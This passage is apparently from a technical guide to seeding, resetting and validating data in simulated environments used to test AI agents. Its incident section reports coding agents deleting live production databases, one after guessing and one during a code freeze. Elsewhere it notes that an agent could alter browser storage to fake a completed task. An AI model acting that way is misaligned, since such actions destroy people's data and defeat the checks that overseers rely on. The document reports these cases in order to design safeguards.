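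Some requests also have conditions that depend on several records together. If Joan wants a kettle and a toaster for under $60 in total, a $45 kettle looks fine by itself but exceeds the budget, because the cheapest toaster costs $20. *CRAB-Bench* (Wang, Sivaraman and Li, 2026) plants both kinds of distractor in a travel-booking database. Its hardest tasks each have one valid combination of two flights, a hotel and an attraction. For each of these tasks, the database contains on average about 1,819 records that break a condition by themselves and 215 that are acceptable alone but fit no complete trip.

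The 1,819 records are less demanding than they appear. Each breaks at least one condition and may break several, so an agent can quickly dismiss or filter out many of them. The 215 are closer to true near misses because each meets every condition that applies to a single record. The four tested models generally booked a correct trip more often when the database held more valid ones, but the weakest, Qwen3 Coder Next, gained little until there were about 53 valid trips per task.

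### When a model invents the records during the test

Some simulators have no seeded database. *Gecko* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which a language model writes the reply to each tool call, using the tool's description and a running summary of what has happened so far. If the agent asks for Joan's orders, the model makes some up.

Such records can contradict each other, so the model's instructions contain rules for consistency. A reply must not conflict with the summary or any earlier successful reply. The model derives identifiers from the request, so that the same request always yields the same order number and a different request yields a different one. If two items in a reply share an identifier, their details must agree. When a record has a start and an end time, the end must come later.

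This design also requires the model to invent a plausible record, instead of returning an error, when an agent looks up something that doesn't exist. That makes it unsuitable for testing whether an agent finds the right record. An agent that mistypes 187 as 178 would receive a convincing order 178 and continue, whereas the real shop would show it another customer's order or refuse the request.

Zhang and colleagues designed *Gecko* to let an agent try out a plan on simulated tools before carrying out the task with real ones. They acknowledge that simulated replies can differ from real ones when a tool depends on a hidden database, such as an airline's reservations. When they ran their method on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, they let the agent read from the benchmark's real database and simulated only the writes.

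### Measuring believability

A reviewer can spot scenery in a product slot, but can't tell by looking at one page at a time whether 200 orders have a realistic mix of statuses. To check that, a tester can compare the distribution of each column with real data. Suppose that in a live shop 90% of orders are delivered, 6% pending and 4% cancelled, while the seeded shop has 80%, 14% and 6%. The differences are 10, 8 and 2 percentage points. Half their sum, 10 points, is a standard measure called total variation distance. The tester would have to change the status of a tenth of the seeded orders to match the live shop. Gruenbaum and colleagues' scores against reference statistics are a broader version of this comparison.

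Because this method compares one column at a time, it would miss errors caused by shuffling, such as delivery dates on pending orders. It also misses oddities within a single account. Joan's three kettles hardly change the figures for 200 orders, but anyone who opened her account would wonder why she needs so many. Dating order 112 two years earlier helps a little, since kettles wear out, but the other two are still an unusual pair.

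Counting linked rows, such as each customer's orders, tests part of the structure that column comparisons leave out. In a real shop, many customers might have placed one order and a few might have placed dozens. A generator that gives every customer the same number of orders can still match the average, so the tester should compare the whole spread of counts, not just the average. But the counts can be realistic even when the contents of the rows are not, for example if all of a customer's orders are for kettles.

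Both comparisons need a real database, and testers often use seeded data because they don't have one. Published statistics can replace it for some columns, but they rarely cover details as specific as how often people buy a second kettle within a month.

A third method is to show a judge, either a person or a language model, one real record and one seeded record and ask which is real. If the judge is right about half the time, it can't tell them apart. In 100 trials, a judge who is only guessing will often get 55 or more right, so a score of 55% with that few trials is weak evidence that the seeded records are recognizable.

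Asking a judge to tell seeded records from real ones can catch flaws that nobody thought to measure, such as complaints that are all equally polite. The result depends heavily on the judge and on what the judge sees. A careless judge will score about 50%, the same as guessing, even when the seeded data is bad. A judge who sees one customer at a time will not notice surnames that differ only by a number. Good data can also fail the test, because the tester has to mask the real records first and a judge may learn to recognize the masking. Even when the judge can't tell the records apart, the test doesn't measure how difficult the agent's task is. An account with a single kettle order can look entirely real and still make the task easy.

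Zhang and colleagues used a more indirect test of whether simulated data are good enough for a particular purpose. They took GPT-4o's solutions to a set of tool-use tasks. The benchmark's official checker had already determined which solutions succeeded. A language model then judged the same solutions twice, once with replies from the real tools and once with replies that *Gecko* had invented. It recognized 96.7% of the successful solutions with the real replies and 91.3% with the invented ones, and it caught 87.5% of the failures either way. The test is narrow because the judge can reach the right verdict from a reply that gives the correct order status, even if its prices and dates look nothing like a real shop's.

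## How is the data loaded, and how is each run returned to the same start?

The tester has to load the kitchen shop's 645 rows into the running application before an agent can use them. The tester can insert them with SQL, create them through the shop's API, or use a state push, which replaces everything the shop has stored with a prepared copy. The same records can produce a different shop depending on the method. Whichever method the tester uses, every run has to start from the resulting state, because different starting orders would make it a different test.

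### One past order, loaded three ways

Order 112, the kettle that Joan has already received, shows the differences well because it lies in the past. Suppose the shop's date is 5 June 2026. Joan placed the order in May 2024 and paid $39 for the kettle, which is product 8 and now costs $45. With SQL, the tester writes the rows directly:

```sql
BEGIN;
INSERT INTO orders
  (order_id, customer_id, status, placed_at, shipped_at, delivered_at)
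VALUES
  (112, 17, 'delivered', '2024-05-14', '2024-05-15', '2024-05-17');
INSERT INTO order_items
  (item_id, order_id, product_id, quantity, unit_price)
VALUES
  (215, 112, 8, 1, 39.00);
COMMIT;
```

BEGIN and COMMIT turn the two inserts into one transaction. The database stores the old dates and the old price exactly as written. A file with all 645 rows usually loads in less than a second.

The drawback is that SQL bypasses the shop's own code, which does more than fill two tables when somebody buys a kettle. If the shop keeps a separate index for its search box, order 112 appears in Joan's list of orders but not in a search for "kettle", so an agent that relies on the search box would miss it through no fault of its own. A cached page may also still show the old number of orders, and any stored total of Joan's spending will be $39 too low.

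Passwords cause a similar problem. A well-built site stores only a hash of each password, which is the output of a one-way function. It checks a login by hashing what the visitor types and comparing the result with the stored hash. If the tester writes the plain password into the database, the comparison fails and Joan can't log in, so the tester has to run the password through the site's own hashing function first.

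With the API, the tester sends the requests that another program would send:

```python
order = api.post("/orders", {
    "customer_id": 17,
    "items": [{"product_id": 8, "quantity": 1}],
})
api.post(f"/orders/{order['order_id']}/ship")
api.post(f"/orders/{order['order_id']}/deliver")
```

The shop's code now checks that the kettle exists and is in stock, adds both rows, and updates the search index and the totals. But it also records today's price of $45 and the current time, so Joan's 2024 order appears to have been placed and received this morning. It lowers the stock by one, although the kettle left the warehouse two years ago. It may also send Joan three emails, so the tester should first redirect the shop's mail to a dummy inbox.

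An API can also reject records that belong in a realistic history. If the shop stopped selling a toaster last year, nobody can order it through the API now, but the database should still contain old orders for it. Loading the shop's data takes up to 665 requests: 40 for customers, 25 for products and as many as three for each order. At a tenth of a second per request, that is about a minute. At the same rate, the roughly 42,000 rows of Michael Scott's simulated computer would take 70 minutes if each row needed one request.

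A state push loads the whole shop at once. If the shop keeps its state in a JSON document (a common text format for structured data), the relevant part looks like this:

```json
{
  "today": "2026-06-05",
  "customers": [{"customer_id": 17, "name": "Joan Pelling"}],
  "products": [{"product_id": 8, "name": "Kettle",
                "price": 45.00, "stock": 12}],
  "orders": [{"order_id": 112, "customer_id": 17,
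              "status": "delivered", "placed_at": "2024-05-14",
              "shipped_at": "2024-05-15", "delivered_at": "2024-05-17"}],
  "order_items": [{"item_id": 215, "order_id": 112, "product_id": 8,
                   "quantity": 1, "unit_price": 39.00}]
}
```

A push replaces everything, so loading this document as it stands would leave the shop with one customer, one product and one order. The full document has to contain all 645 rows. A tester can push a copied database file or saved browser storage in the same way.

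Pushing is fast and exact, but it may involve no checks. A JSON document has no foreign keys, so the tester could assign order 112 to customer 41, who doesn't exist. The tester could also mark the order as delivered but forget the delivery date. No customer could put the shop in that state by using it, and a page may crash because its programmer assumed that every delivered order has a date. An application that keeps data in memory may also show the old state until the tester restarts it.

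| | SQL | API | State push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order number | 112, as written | the next free number | 112, as written |
| Date placed | 14 May 2024 | the time of the request | 14 May 2024 |
| Price paid | $39 | $45 | $39 |
| Stock of kettles | unchanged | one lower | the number in the pushed state |
| Search index | out of date | up to date | correct only if the push includes it |
| Emails to Joan | none | up to three | none |
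| What blocks a bad record | the database's rules | the shop's code and the database's rules | often nothing |

A tester can combine the routes by creating the order through the API and then correcting its dates and price with SQL, although anything the shop has already calculated from today's date, such as a monthly sales report, will stay wrong. Another option is to set the server's clock back to May 2024, send the API request, and move the clock forward again. Either way, the tester needs to do the slow work only once, then can save the finished database and restore that copy before each run.

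Loading data with SQL leaves out more in some applications than in others. *Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) replicates the APIs of Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar, and stores each replica's entire state in database tables. It omits notifications, analytics and caching because the agent can't see them, so there is little outside the tables that SQL could get wrong.

Nine of WebArena-Pro's 20 applications are adapted from existing open-source programs. One of them, the photo library Immich, keeps thumbnails and a machine-learning cache as well as a database. Kerboua and colleagues saved all of these together with the uploaded photos. Inserting only the database rows could have produced a library with no thumbnails.

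### Parents before children

With foreign keys in force, SQL statements have to fill parent tables before the tables that refer to them. For the shop, that gives three steps:

1. Insert customers and products, which have no foreign keys.
2. Insert orders, which refer to customers.
3. Insert order_items, which refer to orders and products.

To empty the shop, the tester deletes in the opposite order.

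One early error can make later rows fail. If the database rejects the row for Joan, customer 17, it also rejects her five orders and every line of those orders. With one product in each order, 11 of the 645 rows fail, or 1.7%. That is well under Agent World Model's 10% limit, but the only account the task concerns is missing. Loading everything in one transaction is safer, because any error then cancels the whole load and the tester can't overlook it.

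Some tables refer to each other in a circle. Suppose the shop adds a column to customers that holds each customer's latest order. Now the tester can't fully load either table before the other. The tester can insert the customers with that column empty, insert the orders, and then fill in the column. Many databases also let a designer postpone the foreign-key checks until the end of the transaction, when both tables are complete.

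SQLite, the database behind the replicas in *WebHarbor*, normally ignores foreign keys unless the application turns enforcement on each time it connects. If a seeding script doesn't do this, it can insert an order for customer 41 without an error even if there is no customer 41.

### Producing the same rows every time

A seeding program should produce the same rows each time it fills an empty shop, and it should change nothing when run again on a shop that already has its data. A program can meet one of these requirements and fail the other.

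A fixed random seed helps keep the generated data the same but isn't sufficient. Suppose a program draws the prices of 25 products and then the dates of 200 orders from one stream of random numbers. Adding a 26th product shifts every later draw, so all the order dates change. Giving each table its own random seed prevents this. The program should also calculate dates from a fixed day, not the computer's clock.

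The same password can have a different hash after each load because most password hashing functions mix in a random value, called a salt, to make stolen passwords harder to guess. Text from a language model may also vary between loads. Generating these values once and saving the finished database is usually simpler than reproducing them at every load.

In a PostgreSQL database, loading orders with explicit numbers can make an agent's first purchase fail. PostgreSQL typically numbers new rows from a separate counter, and an INSERT that supplies its own number doesn't advance that counter. After the tester loads orders 1 to 200, the counter may still be at the beginning, so the agent's first order gets number 1, which is already taken. The last step of the load should therefore set the counter to 200.

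To meet the second requirement, the program must be able to detect that its data is already there. Otherwise, a second run either stops with an error because order 1 already exists, or adds another 200 orders under new numbers. With the duplicates, Joan would have two pending kettle orders, and her request would no longer have one right answer.

### Fixing the clock

Fixed rows also need a fixed "today" in every part of the test that uses the date. The server uses a clock to stamp new orders, the browser may use its own to display "placed 3 days ago", and the agent may have a date in its instructions. If the tester fixes only the server's clock at 5 June 2026, a page opened in December could show Joan's new order as six months old.

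Time zones can also affect which records match a request. An order placed at 11:30 p.m. on 14 May in New York falls on 15 May in London, so "my order from 14 May" could match it in one city but not the other. Garg and colleagues lock the date selectors and time zones in REAL.

Tasks with relative dates depend most directly on keeping the simulated date fixed. In one calendar task, Pysklo and colleagues ask the agent to plan a party for a meteor shower "this Saturday at midnight" and to find an hour on Saturday evening when a colleague is free. If "today" moved with the real calendar, "this Saturday" would soon fall on a day with no seeded appointments. The colleague would seem to be free all evening, so the agent would no longer have to check her schedule.

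Writing the full date into a task removes the ambiguity, but the replica still needs a fixed clock. Kerboua and colleagues include a task to find the fastest flight from New York to Los Angeles on 15 June 2026. That day has passed, so a replica running on the real date would have to accept searches for past flights, which ordinary booking sites don't do.

A tester could instead move all the dates forward at each load, so that Joan's order is always three days old and the shop looks current at any time of year. However, the rows then change from day to day, which makes it harder to compare the loaded database with a saved copy. The weekdays change too, so an order that was due on a Monday may now be due on a Sunday.

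Stopping the clock completely gives everything the agent does the same timestamp, so a list sorted newest first can't rank two orders from the same run. Timers also never finish, which rules out tasks where the agent has to wait for something to happen. A clock that starts at the same moment in every run and then advances normally avoids both problems.

### REAL keeps its state in the browser

In REAL, a state push can greatly simplify a test because the sites keep their state in the browser and have no server database to load. They use localStorage, a small store that the browser keeps separately for each website. Its contents survive when the agent moves to another page, reloads or opens a second tab, so a booking made on one page still exists on the next.

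Garg and colleagues control a run through special addresses on each site:

1. The tester opens `/config` with settings for the run, such as a slow connection or an error when the ride-hailing site looks for a driver.
2. The agent works on the site.
3. The agent opens `/submit` to finish a run for the public leaderboard. This captures the final storage and the agent's answer.
4. Opening `/clear` empties the storage for the next run.

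Each browser has its own storage, so many agents can use the same site without affecting each other. Garg and colleagues host the sites publicly, so a tester has nothing to install. But the tester depends on the host, and an update to a site could make later scores hard to compare with earlier ones. Running WebArena-Pro's applications locally avoids that, because the tester chooses the version.

The same separation rules out tasks that involve two users. If the kitchen shop worked this way, a warehouse worker using another browser would still see order 187 as pending after Joan's agent cancelled it.

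Another weakness is that Garg and colleagues allow agents low-level control of the browser. Agents with this control can run their own JavaScript in the page, which can normally write to localStorage. An agent could therefore mark an order as cancelled without pressing Cancel or meeting any rule in the shop's code, and the final state would look the same as after a proper cancellation. If the data were in a server database, the agent would have to get past the server's checks to do this.

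Two generated suites also start from prepared data. *WebHarbor* reports that CUA-Gym supplies an initial state for each task and that each WebArena-Infinity application starts from a seeded state. This description doesn't establish whether either suite loads its data through browser storage, a database file or something else.

A tester can prepare a separate state for each task or one state for the whole application. With separate states, the tester can add near misses for one task without affecting the others. With a shared state, the tester has only one copy to build and check, but adding a second pending kettle order for a new task would make Joan's original request ambiguous.

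### A new database or container for each run

One way to undo an agent's changes is to give every run its own copy of the data and throw the copy away afterwards. Pysklo and colleagues do this inside a single PostgreSQL database. PostgreSQL uses the word "schema" for a named group of tables, and two schemas can each contain a table called messages without conflict. A run proceeds as follows:

1. The system creates a new schema, named after the run, with the same empty tables as a template.
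2. It fills them with `INSERT ... SELECT`, a command that copies rows from one table to another inside the database.
3. When the agent sends a request to Slack's normal address, the system redirects it to the replica and adds the run's identifier.
4. The replica reads the identifier and connects only to that run's schema, so the agent can't read or change another run's data.
5. The system saves the tables before and after the agent works, for use in scoring, and finally deletes the schema.

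For the kitchen shop, step 2 would need commands such as `INSERT INTO run_42.orders SELECT * FROM template.orders`. If the foreign keys are already active, customers and products have to be copied before orders. The rows never leave the database, and no program has to generate them again.

Because each run has its own copy of the data, many runs can take place at once. Pysklo and colleagues ran nine models on 224 tasks, nine times each, for a total of 18,144 runs. With one shared copy, each run would have had to wait for the system to reset the data after the previous run. Their method works because the replicas store everything in database tables. An application that keeps uploaded files or a search index outside the database would also need a separate copy of those for each run.

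Kerboua and colleagues copy the whole application instead. Each WebArena-Pro site runs in a container, an isolated package with a program and everything it needs. A container starts from an image, a saved template that doesn't change, and anything the agent changes stays in that container. Before each task, the benchmark starts a fresh container, waits until the site is ready, logs in through the normal login page and opens the task's first page.

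Most of the images already contain the seed data, so starting a container is enough to load it. Only ERPNext, a business-management program, loads its data each time the container starts. Preparing the data in advance moves the slow work to when the developer builds the image. It also captures derived files, such as Immich's thumbnails, without anyone having to list them.

The drawback is that the 20 compressed images take up about 45 GB of storage. They range from 48.8 MB for a university course site to 30.1 GB for a video site, which accounts for two thirds of the total. Of the 300 tasks, 96 use several sites, so each of those needs several containers in their original state.

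The tester has to reset the agent's workspace as well as the website. The coding agents that Kerboua and colleagues tested could use a terminal and write files on their own machine. In one failed run, an agent created the requested files locally but never finished adding them to the file-sharing site. If such files, or an agent's notes on how it solved a task, remained for the next run, they would give that run's agent an advantage that comparing databases wouldn't reveal.

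### WebHarbor compares the database byte for byte

*WebHarbor* gives each run an isolated container for its website. At startup, the system copies a frozen SQLite file, the seed, to create the live database. It also saves a snapshot that only the administrator account can read, so the agent can't alter the record of the starting state. Each task begins in a new browser session, without old cookies or browser storage.

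Its makers require the live database to match the seed byte for byte after a reset, so a single different bit is a failure. The check needs no list of tables or columns, and it would catch a leftover row in a table that nobody had thought to inspect.

Starting a site can break an exact match because the site runs its seeding functions each time. A function might check the shop's 200 orders, insert any that are missing and then commit. If none are missing, it still commits. According to the instructions in *WebHarbor*, a commit that changes no data can still alter SQLite's metadata, the information the file holds about itself. The file's bytes would then differ even though the orders are identical.

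SQLite's file header, for example, contains a counter that goes up after a transaction modifies the file. A seeding function that deletes all the orders and inserts the same ones again would leave the shop's contents unchanged but raise the counter. It might also put the rows in different places in the file.

The remedy is to check once, at the top of the function, and to leave before any write:

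```python
def seed_orders():
    if Order.query.first() is not None:
        return  # already seeded: no insert, update or commit
    for row in ORDERS:
        db.session.add(Order(**row))
    db.session.commit()
```

This version relies on the single commit at the end. If the function committed after every order and crashed at the 90th, the next start would treat the existing orders as a complete set and skip the other 111.

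The coding agent is instructed to start the site from the proposed seed, run every seeding function again, reset the site and restart it, comparing the files after each step. A separate test makes a change through the web pages and restarts the site without a reset. The change must still be there afterward, because a real shop doesn't lose its customers' orders when the server restarts. This test catches a site that copies the seed over its database at every start. Such a site would pass all the byte comparisons, but a restart during a run would erase the work of the agent being tested.

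Requiring the database to match byte for byte is stricter than a test needs, since the agent never sees the counter in the header. But a script can check for an exact match, whereas allowing some differences would require somebody to decide which ones are harmless. The rule covers only the database; the images come from a separate collection with a fixed version number. A match also doesn't show that the seed data was correct. If order 112 has a delivery date before its purchase date, each reset restores that error. Finding it requires checks on the writes themselves.

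The reset takes 6.68 seconds on average and 9 seconds or less in 90% of cases. Setting up a new environment takes 7.43 seconds on average. Both averages include data transfer and the work of the software that manages the environments, so the file copy may account for only a small part of the time. Resetting once for each of the 306 tasks in the test set would take about 34 minutes if the resets ran one after another.

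Training needs far more resets. *WebHarbor* reports 100 rounds of training with 48 groups of five attempts, or 24,000 attempts, not counting groups that the training method discarded. At one reset per attempt, the resets would take about 45 hours. Running many environments in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computing time.

### When one task's changes reach the next

Kerboua and colleagues report that WebArena, VisualWebArena and WebChoreArena don't reset their state between tasks, so a change made during one task can affect the result of another.

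Suppose the kitchen shop worked like this, and the task after Joan's cancellation asked how many of her orders were pending. The seed data has three pending orders: the kettle, the toaster and the descaler. An agent that correctly cancelled the kettle will find two. If the expected answer is three, that agent fails the second task because it succeeded at the first, while an agent that cancelled nothing passes. Changing the expected answer to two doesn't fix this, because an agent that failed to cancel the kettle would then fail both tasks, even if it counted correctly.

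Running the tasks in a fixed order doesn't help, because the state in which each task starts still depends on what agents did in the earlier ones. Running them in parallel is worse, because one agent might buy the last kettle while another is comparing kettles.

Testers have a practical reason to accept this. *WebHarbor* says older self-hosted suites take a lot of resources to run and reset. WebHarbor and WebArena-Pro compete with those suites, so both have an interest in pointing out the weakness, but the mechanism is clear without relying on their claims. Self-hosted suites can still be reset for each task, as Kerboua and colleagues report of two earlier benchmarks, OSWorld and TheAgentCompany.

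A tester can do fewer resets by resetting only after tasks that are supposed to change something. This would skip nearly two thirds of the resets in WebHarbor's suite, where most tasks change no stored data. But an agent asked only to look up Joan's pending orders might cancel one by mistake, and every later task would then start without it. Skipping resets is safe only if the tester checks for changes after each run and resets the shop if there are any.

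## How are seeding writes checked before they take effect?

A reset restores any mistakes in the seed, so it is best to catch a bad record before it enters the seed. The same checks work whether the record comes from a script, a language model or a person typing SQL, since any of them can leave out a condition or get a date wrong.

The checks guard against four kinds of harm:

- The write reaches the wrong database, such as the live shop's.
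- It deletes or overwrites too much. For example, a change meant for one order alters all 200.
- It breaks the links between records. Deleting customer 17 could leave five orders that belong to nobody.
- It sets off something outside the database, such as an email to a real customer or a charge to a real card.

### How a coding agent deleted a live database

Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that on 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database, the one used by the live service, of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) gives the account of the founder, Jeremy Crane. He said the agent was doing a routine task in staging, a rehearsal copy of the live system, when it ran into a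 credential mismatch. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted the database. The deletion took about nine seconds.

A seeding program could easily make the same mistake, though this agent wasn't seeding data. In the explanation Crane published, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and hadn't checked. A model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence of why it acted. The request is better documented, because Railway published it.

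In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains on Railway's behalf why nothing stopped the agent's deletion request. The agent found an access token on the user's machine, and the token covered everything in the customer's account. Railway also offers tokens limited to one project or one environment, but Abdelwahab concedes that the setup process didn't make the right choice obvious. Users had 48 hours to undo a deletion made in Railway's dashboard, but the API deleted the volume at once. This difference was publicly known. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's forum, a customer asked for help after losing a volume on 13 April, and an employee replied that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent.

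The request also made the volume's backups look unavailable. After about 30 hours of disruption, Railway's chief executive reached Crane, and Railway restored the data within 30 minutes. Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* reported that some data could not be recovered, but Crane and Railway both say the recovery succeeded. Railway has since applied the same 48-hour delay to API deletions.

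Crane and Railway disagree about the main fault. Crane blames an API that required no confirmation, and he wants a confirmation step that an agent can't complete by itself, such as a text message. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, blames a "rogue customer AI" with a token that allowed everything. A token limited to staging would have blocked the request, and a confirmation step could have prevented the loss by giving a person the chance to notice which volume the request named.

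Written instructions did not stop the agents in two incidents. In its reply to Crane, the agent quoted a rule against guessing that it had just broken. In 2025, an agent from the coding company Replit deleted a live database during a "code and action freeze" that was supposed to prevent any changes (Fortune, 2025). The checks therefore have to be in code that the person or agent proposing the write can't skip.

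### Seven steps for a SQL write

For the kitchen shop, a program between the proposer and the database could work in this order:

1. Confirm that the target is the test shop. The program reads a label from the database itself, such as a one-row table called environment that exists only in the test copy. A name in a settings file isn't enough, because the settings may be the very thing that is wrong. On the live database the query fails, since it has no such table, and the program stops.
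2. Connect through an account with few rights. The account might be able to read every table but add and change rows only in orders and order_items. SQLite has no accounts, so with a SQLite replica the nearest equivalent is to give the program access to the test file and no other.
3. Parse the SQL. A parser breaks each statement into its parts, so the program can allow only INSERT and UPDATE, and only on the listed tables. Searching the text for dangerous words works less well. It would reject a customer who lives at 4 Drop Lane, because DROP is the command that removes a table.
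4. Require a row condition and a row limit. Every UPDATE must have a WHERE clause, which restricts it to certain rows. The tester also sets the largest number of rows that the write may change. A model that proposes the write shouldn't choose its own limit.
5. Execute the statements inside a transaction, without committing them. The database reports how many rows each statement changed, and the program compares the total with the limit.
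6. Test the invariants, which are conditions that must hold in every valid state.
7. Commit if every check passes. Otherwise roll back, which cancels everything done in the transaction, and log the reason so that the proposer can correct the write.

An invariant is easy to test if the tester writes it as a query for the rows that break it:

```sql
-- Each query should return no rows.
SELECT order_id FROM orders
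 WHERE delivered_at < placed_at;

SELECT order_id FROM orders
 WHERE status = 'delivered' AND delivered_at IS NULL;

SELECT order_id FROM orders
 WHERE order_id NOT IN (SELECT order_id FROM order_items);
```

The first two checks apply to one row at a time, so the database's designer could build them into the table as constraints, which the database would enforce on every write. The third check finds orders with no lines. It has to run at the end of the transaction, because every new order is empty until its first line is inserted.

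With a small change, the same program can do a dry run. It carries out the first six steps, lists the rows that would change and then always rolls back. Railway similarly collects changes to a customer's servers and databases into a list that the customer can review before any of them takes effect.

Rolling back a dry run doesn't always restore everything. In PostgreSQL, the counter that numbers new orders keeps its new value, so the next order may be number 202 even though 201 doesn't exist. In MySQL, a command such as DROP TABLE commits automatically, and a later rollback won't bring the table back. Doing the dry run on a disposable copy of the database avoids both problems.

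### Three writes to the kitchen shop

Suppose the shop holds its usual 200 orders, and someone proposes each of these writes separately:

```sql
-- A. A new toaster order for customer 9
INSERT INTO orders (order_id, customer_id, status, placed_at)
VALUES (201, 9, 'pending', '2026-06-04');
INSERT INTO order_items
  (item_id, order_id, product_id, quantity, unit_price)
VALUES (381, 201, 11, 1, 30.00);

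-- B. Meant to mark order 194 as shipped
UPDATE orders SET status = 'shipped';

-- C. A past toaster order for customer 12
INSERT INTO orders (order_id, customer_id, status,
                    placed_at, shipped_at, delivered_at)
VALUES (201, 12, 'delivered',
        '2026-05-20', '2026-05-21', '2026-05-02');
INSERT INTO order_items
  (item_id, order_id, product_id, quantity, unit_price)
VALUES (381, 201, 11, 1, 30.00);
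```

| Check | A: new order | B: update | C: past order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test database | yes | yes | yes |
| Account's rights | enough | enough | enough |
| Statement type and table | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| WHERE clause | not needed | missing | not needed |
| Rows changed and limit | 2, limit 2 | 200, limit 1 | 2, limit 2 |
| Foreign keys | valid | valid | valid |
| Invariants | hold | not tested | order 201 fails |
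| Result | commit | refuse | roll back |

Write B should have ended with `WHERE order_id = 194`. As written, it would mark every order as shipped, including Joan's pending kettle order. It would then be too late for her to cancel, and an agent that correctly told her so would fail the test.

The program rejects write B before it touches any row, because it has no WHERE clause. The row limit is still necessary, because a WHERE clause can match every row. A model that receives the error "WHERE clause required" might add `WHERE order_id > 0`, which is true of every order. The new write passes the parser, but the database reports 200 changed rows against a limit of one, so the program rolls it back.

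Write C has a typo. The parcel arrived on 22 May, but the statement has 2 May, which is 18 days before customer 12 placed the order. Only the first invariant catches the mistake, because 2 May is a real date, customer 12 and product 11 exist, and the number of rows is right.

A script needs these checks too, as one published generator shows. *Simplified testing with Gradient™ AI SQL Agent Template* (Mitra, 2025) describes an assistant from the hosting company DigitalOcean that can only read the database. It generates INSERT statements and sensibly leaves a person to review and run them. The tutorial lists safeguards such as record limits and data integrity, but the only one in its printed code doubles the quotation marks inside text values, so that a name like O'Brien doesn't break the statement.

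The same code gives each order a random customer number between 1 and the number of orders. With the kitchen shop's 200 orders and 40 customers, about four orders in five would belong to customers who don't exist. The database would reject those rows only if it enforces foreign keys.

### The same checks through an API

When the tester loads data through the shop's API, the shop's own code does some of the checking. The tester still has to control where each request goes and what action it triggers.

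The program first checks that the request's host is on a short list of allowed hosts, such as shop.test, and that its method is allowed. Web APIs commonly use GET to read, POST to create and DELETE to remove, so a seeding program might allow only GET and POST. The PocketOS deletion would have passed such a check because it was a POST request to Railway's usual address. Railway's API uses GraphQL, in which the request body names the operation, in this case volumeDelete. For such an API, the program has to read the body and allow only listed operations, which wouldn't include volumeDelete.

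The next check covers the payload, which is the data in the request. A schema for a new order would require a whole number for customer_id and at least one item, each with a product and a positive quantity. It should also reject any field it doesn't define. Otherwise a model could add a field that requests a confirmation email, and the shop might send one.

A precondition is something that must be true before the request is sent. For example, before calling cancel_order to seed a cancelled order, the program reads the order and checks that it is still pending. The order's status can change after the check if other programs are using the shop, so it's safest to seed while nothing else is running.

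After the request, the program reads the record back and compares it with the intended one. For order 112, this would reveal the wrong date and price. Reading back also helps when a request times out. The shop may have created the order before the connection failed, so resending the request without checking could give Joan a second pending order for the kettle.

Reading the data back can mislead if the program looks for the wrong thing. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, a Railway user, meirelon, reported that deletions seemed to succeed but had no effect, since the volumes still appeared in the list. The user kept repeating the command. Railway replied that the deletions had worked and that the volumes would stay visible during the 48-hour delay, which protects customers from accidental deletion.

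An API usually has no rollback. Each request takes effect on its own, and the tester can undo it only by sending another, if a suitable one exists. Cancelling an unwanted order still leaves a cancelled order in Joan's history, and no request can recall a sent email. The payment and mail services therefore both need dummies, and the tester should keep a copy of the database to restore if the load goes wrong. Cutting the test system off from outside networks adds protection in case a dummy is missing.

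### A formal rule for accepting a write

Agent environments document parts of this sequence. Agent World Model runs its generated statements in isolation, and the database rejects faulty ones. Era by Eon's simulated products reject all writes. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) states a fuller rule. The team, which is not the one that built Gecko, generated 500 websites for training agents, covering shopping, banking, healthcare and three other fields.

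Most actions on these sites, such as scrolling or opening a page, change no stored data. Each button that does change data has a marker, which specifies when the operation is allowed and which fields it may read and write. When the agent presses such a button, a generative model called the state writer proposes a change to the database. The simulator applies the change only if it belongs to this set:

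U(s, a) = { δ : pre(s, a) = 1, RW(δ) ⊆ R ∪ W, b ⊕ δ ⊨ D, Inv(s ⊕ δ) = 1 }

Here s is the current state, a is the agent's action and δ is the proposed change. The database is b, and b ⊕ δ is the database after the change. If Joan's agent presses Cancel beside order 187, the four conditions work like this:

- pre(s, a) = 1 means that the precondition holds. The order must still be pending.
- RW(δ) ⊆ R ∪ W means that the change reads and writes only fields on the marker's lists. R holds the fields it may read and W the fields it may write. Cancelling may change the order's status and the stock, but not Joan's address.
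- b ⊕ δ ⊨ D means that the new database fits its schema D. The stock must still be a number, for instance.
- Inv(s ⊕ δ) = 1 means that the invariants hold afterward. They cover the identity of records, permissions and workflow as well as the schema. Joan may cancel only her own orders, and a delivered order can't become pending again.

If any condition fails, the simulator keeps the old state and records the rejected change in a log. The state writer also supplies a short justification with its proposal, but no condition depends on it, so a bad write can't pass because its justification is persuasive.

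The second condition is too loose because it combines the two lists, so a change may write to a field that the marker lists only for reading. For example, the Cancel button has to read shipped_at to check whether the parcel has left. A proposal that also altered shipped_at would meet the condition, because that field is on one of the lists. A stricter condition would require every field read to be in R and every field written to be in W.

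Zhang and colleagues designed the rule for changes that an agent causes during training. The seed data go through separate checks and repairs before training starts. But the rule doesn't depend on who proposes a change, so a seeding program could apply it with δ as the rows to insert.

When they removed this validation, the share of updates that broke an invariant rose from 2.8% to 14.3%. They then trained a small model on the sites by reinforcement learning. Averaged over three training runs, its success rate on unseen synthetic sites was 58.7% with validation and 48.1% without it. Removing the check that each task is possible had a larger effect, lowering the success rate to 38.5%. The experiment removed the validation as a whole, so it did not measure the effect of each condition separately. It also tested the effect on training, not on evaluation.

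Rejecting every change that breaks an invariant should leave no violations, so the remaining 2.8% presumably broke conditions that the researchers measured but the validator didn't test.

Another drawback of the training method is that it lowers the agent's reward each time the simulator rejects a change. If the agent correctly presses Cancel and the state writer drafts a faulty update, the order stays pending and the agent loses reward for the state writer's mistake. Ordinary code behind the Cancel button would avoid this, since it makes the same update every time.

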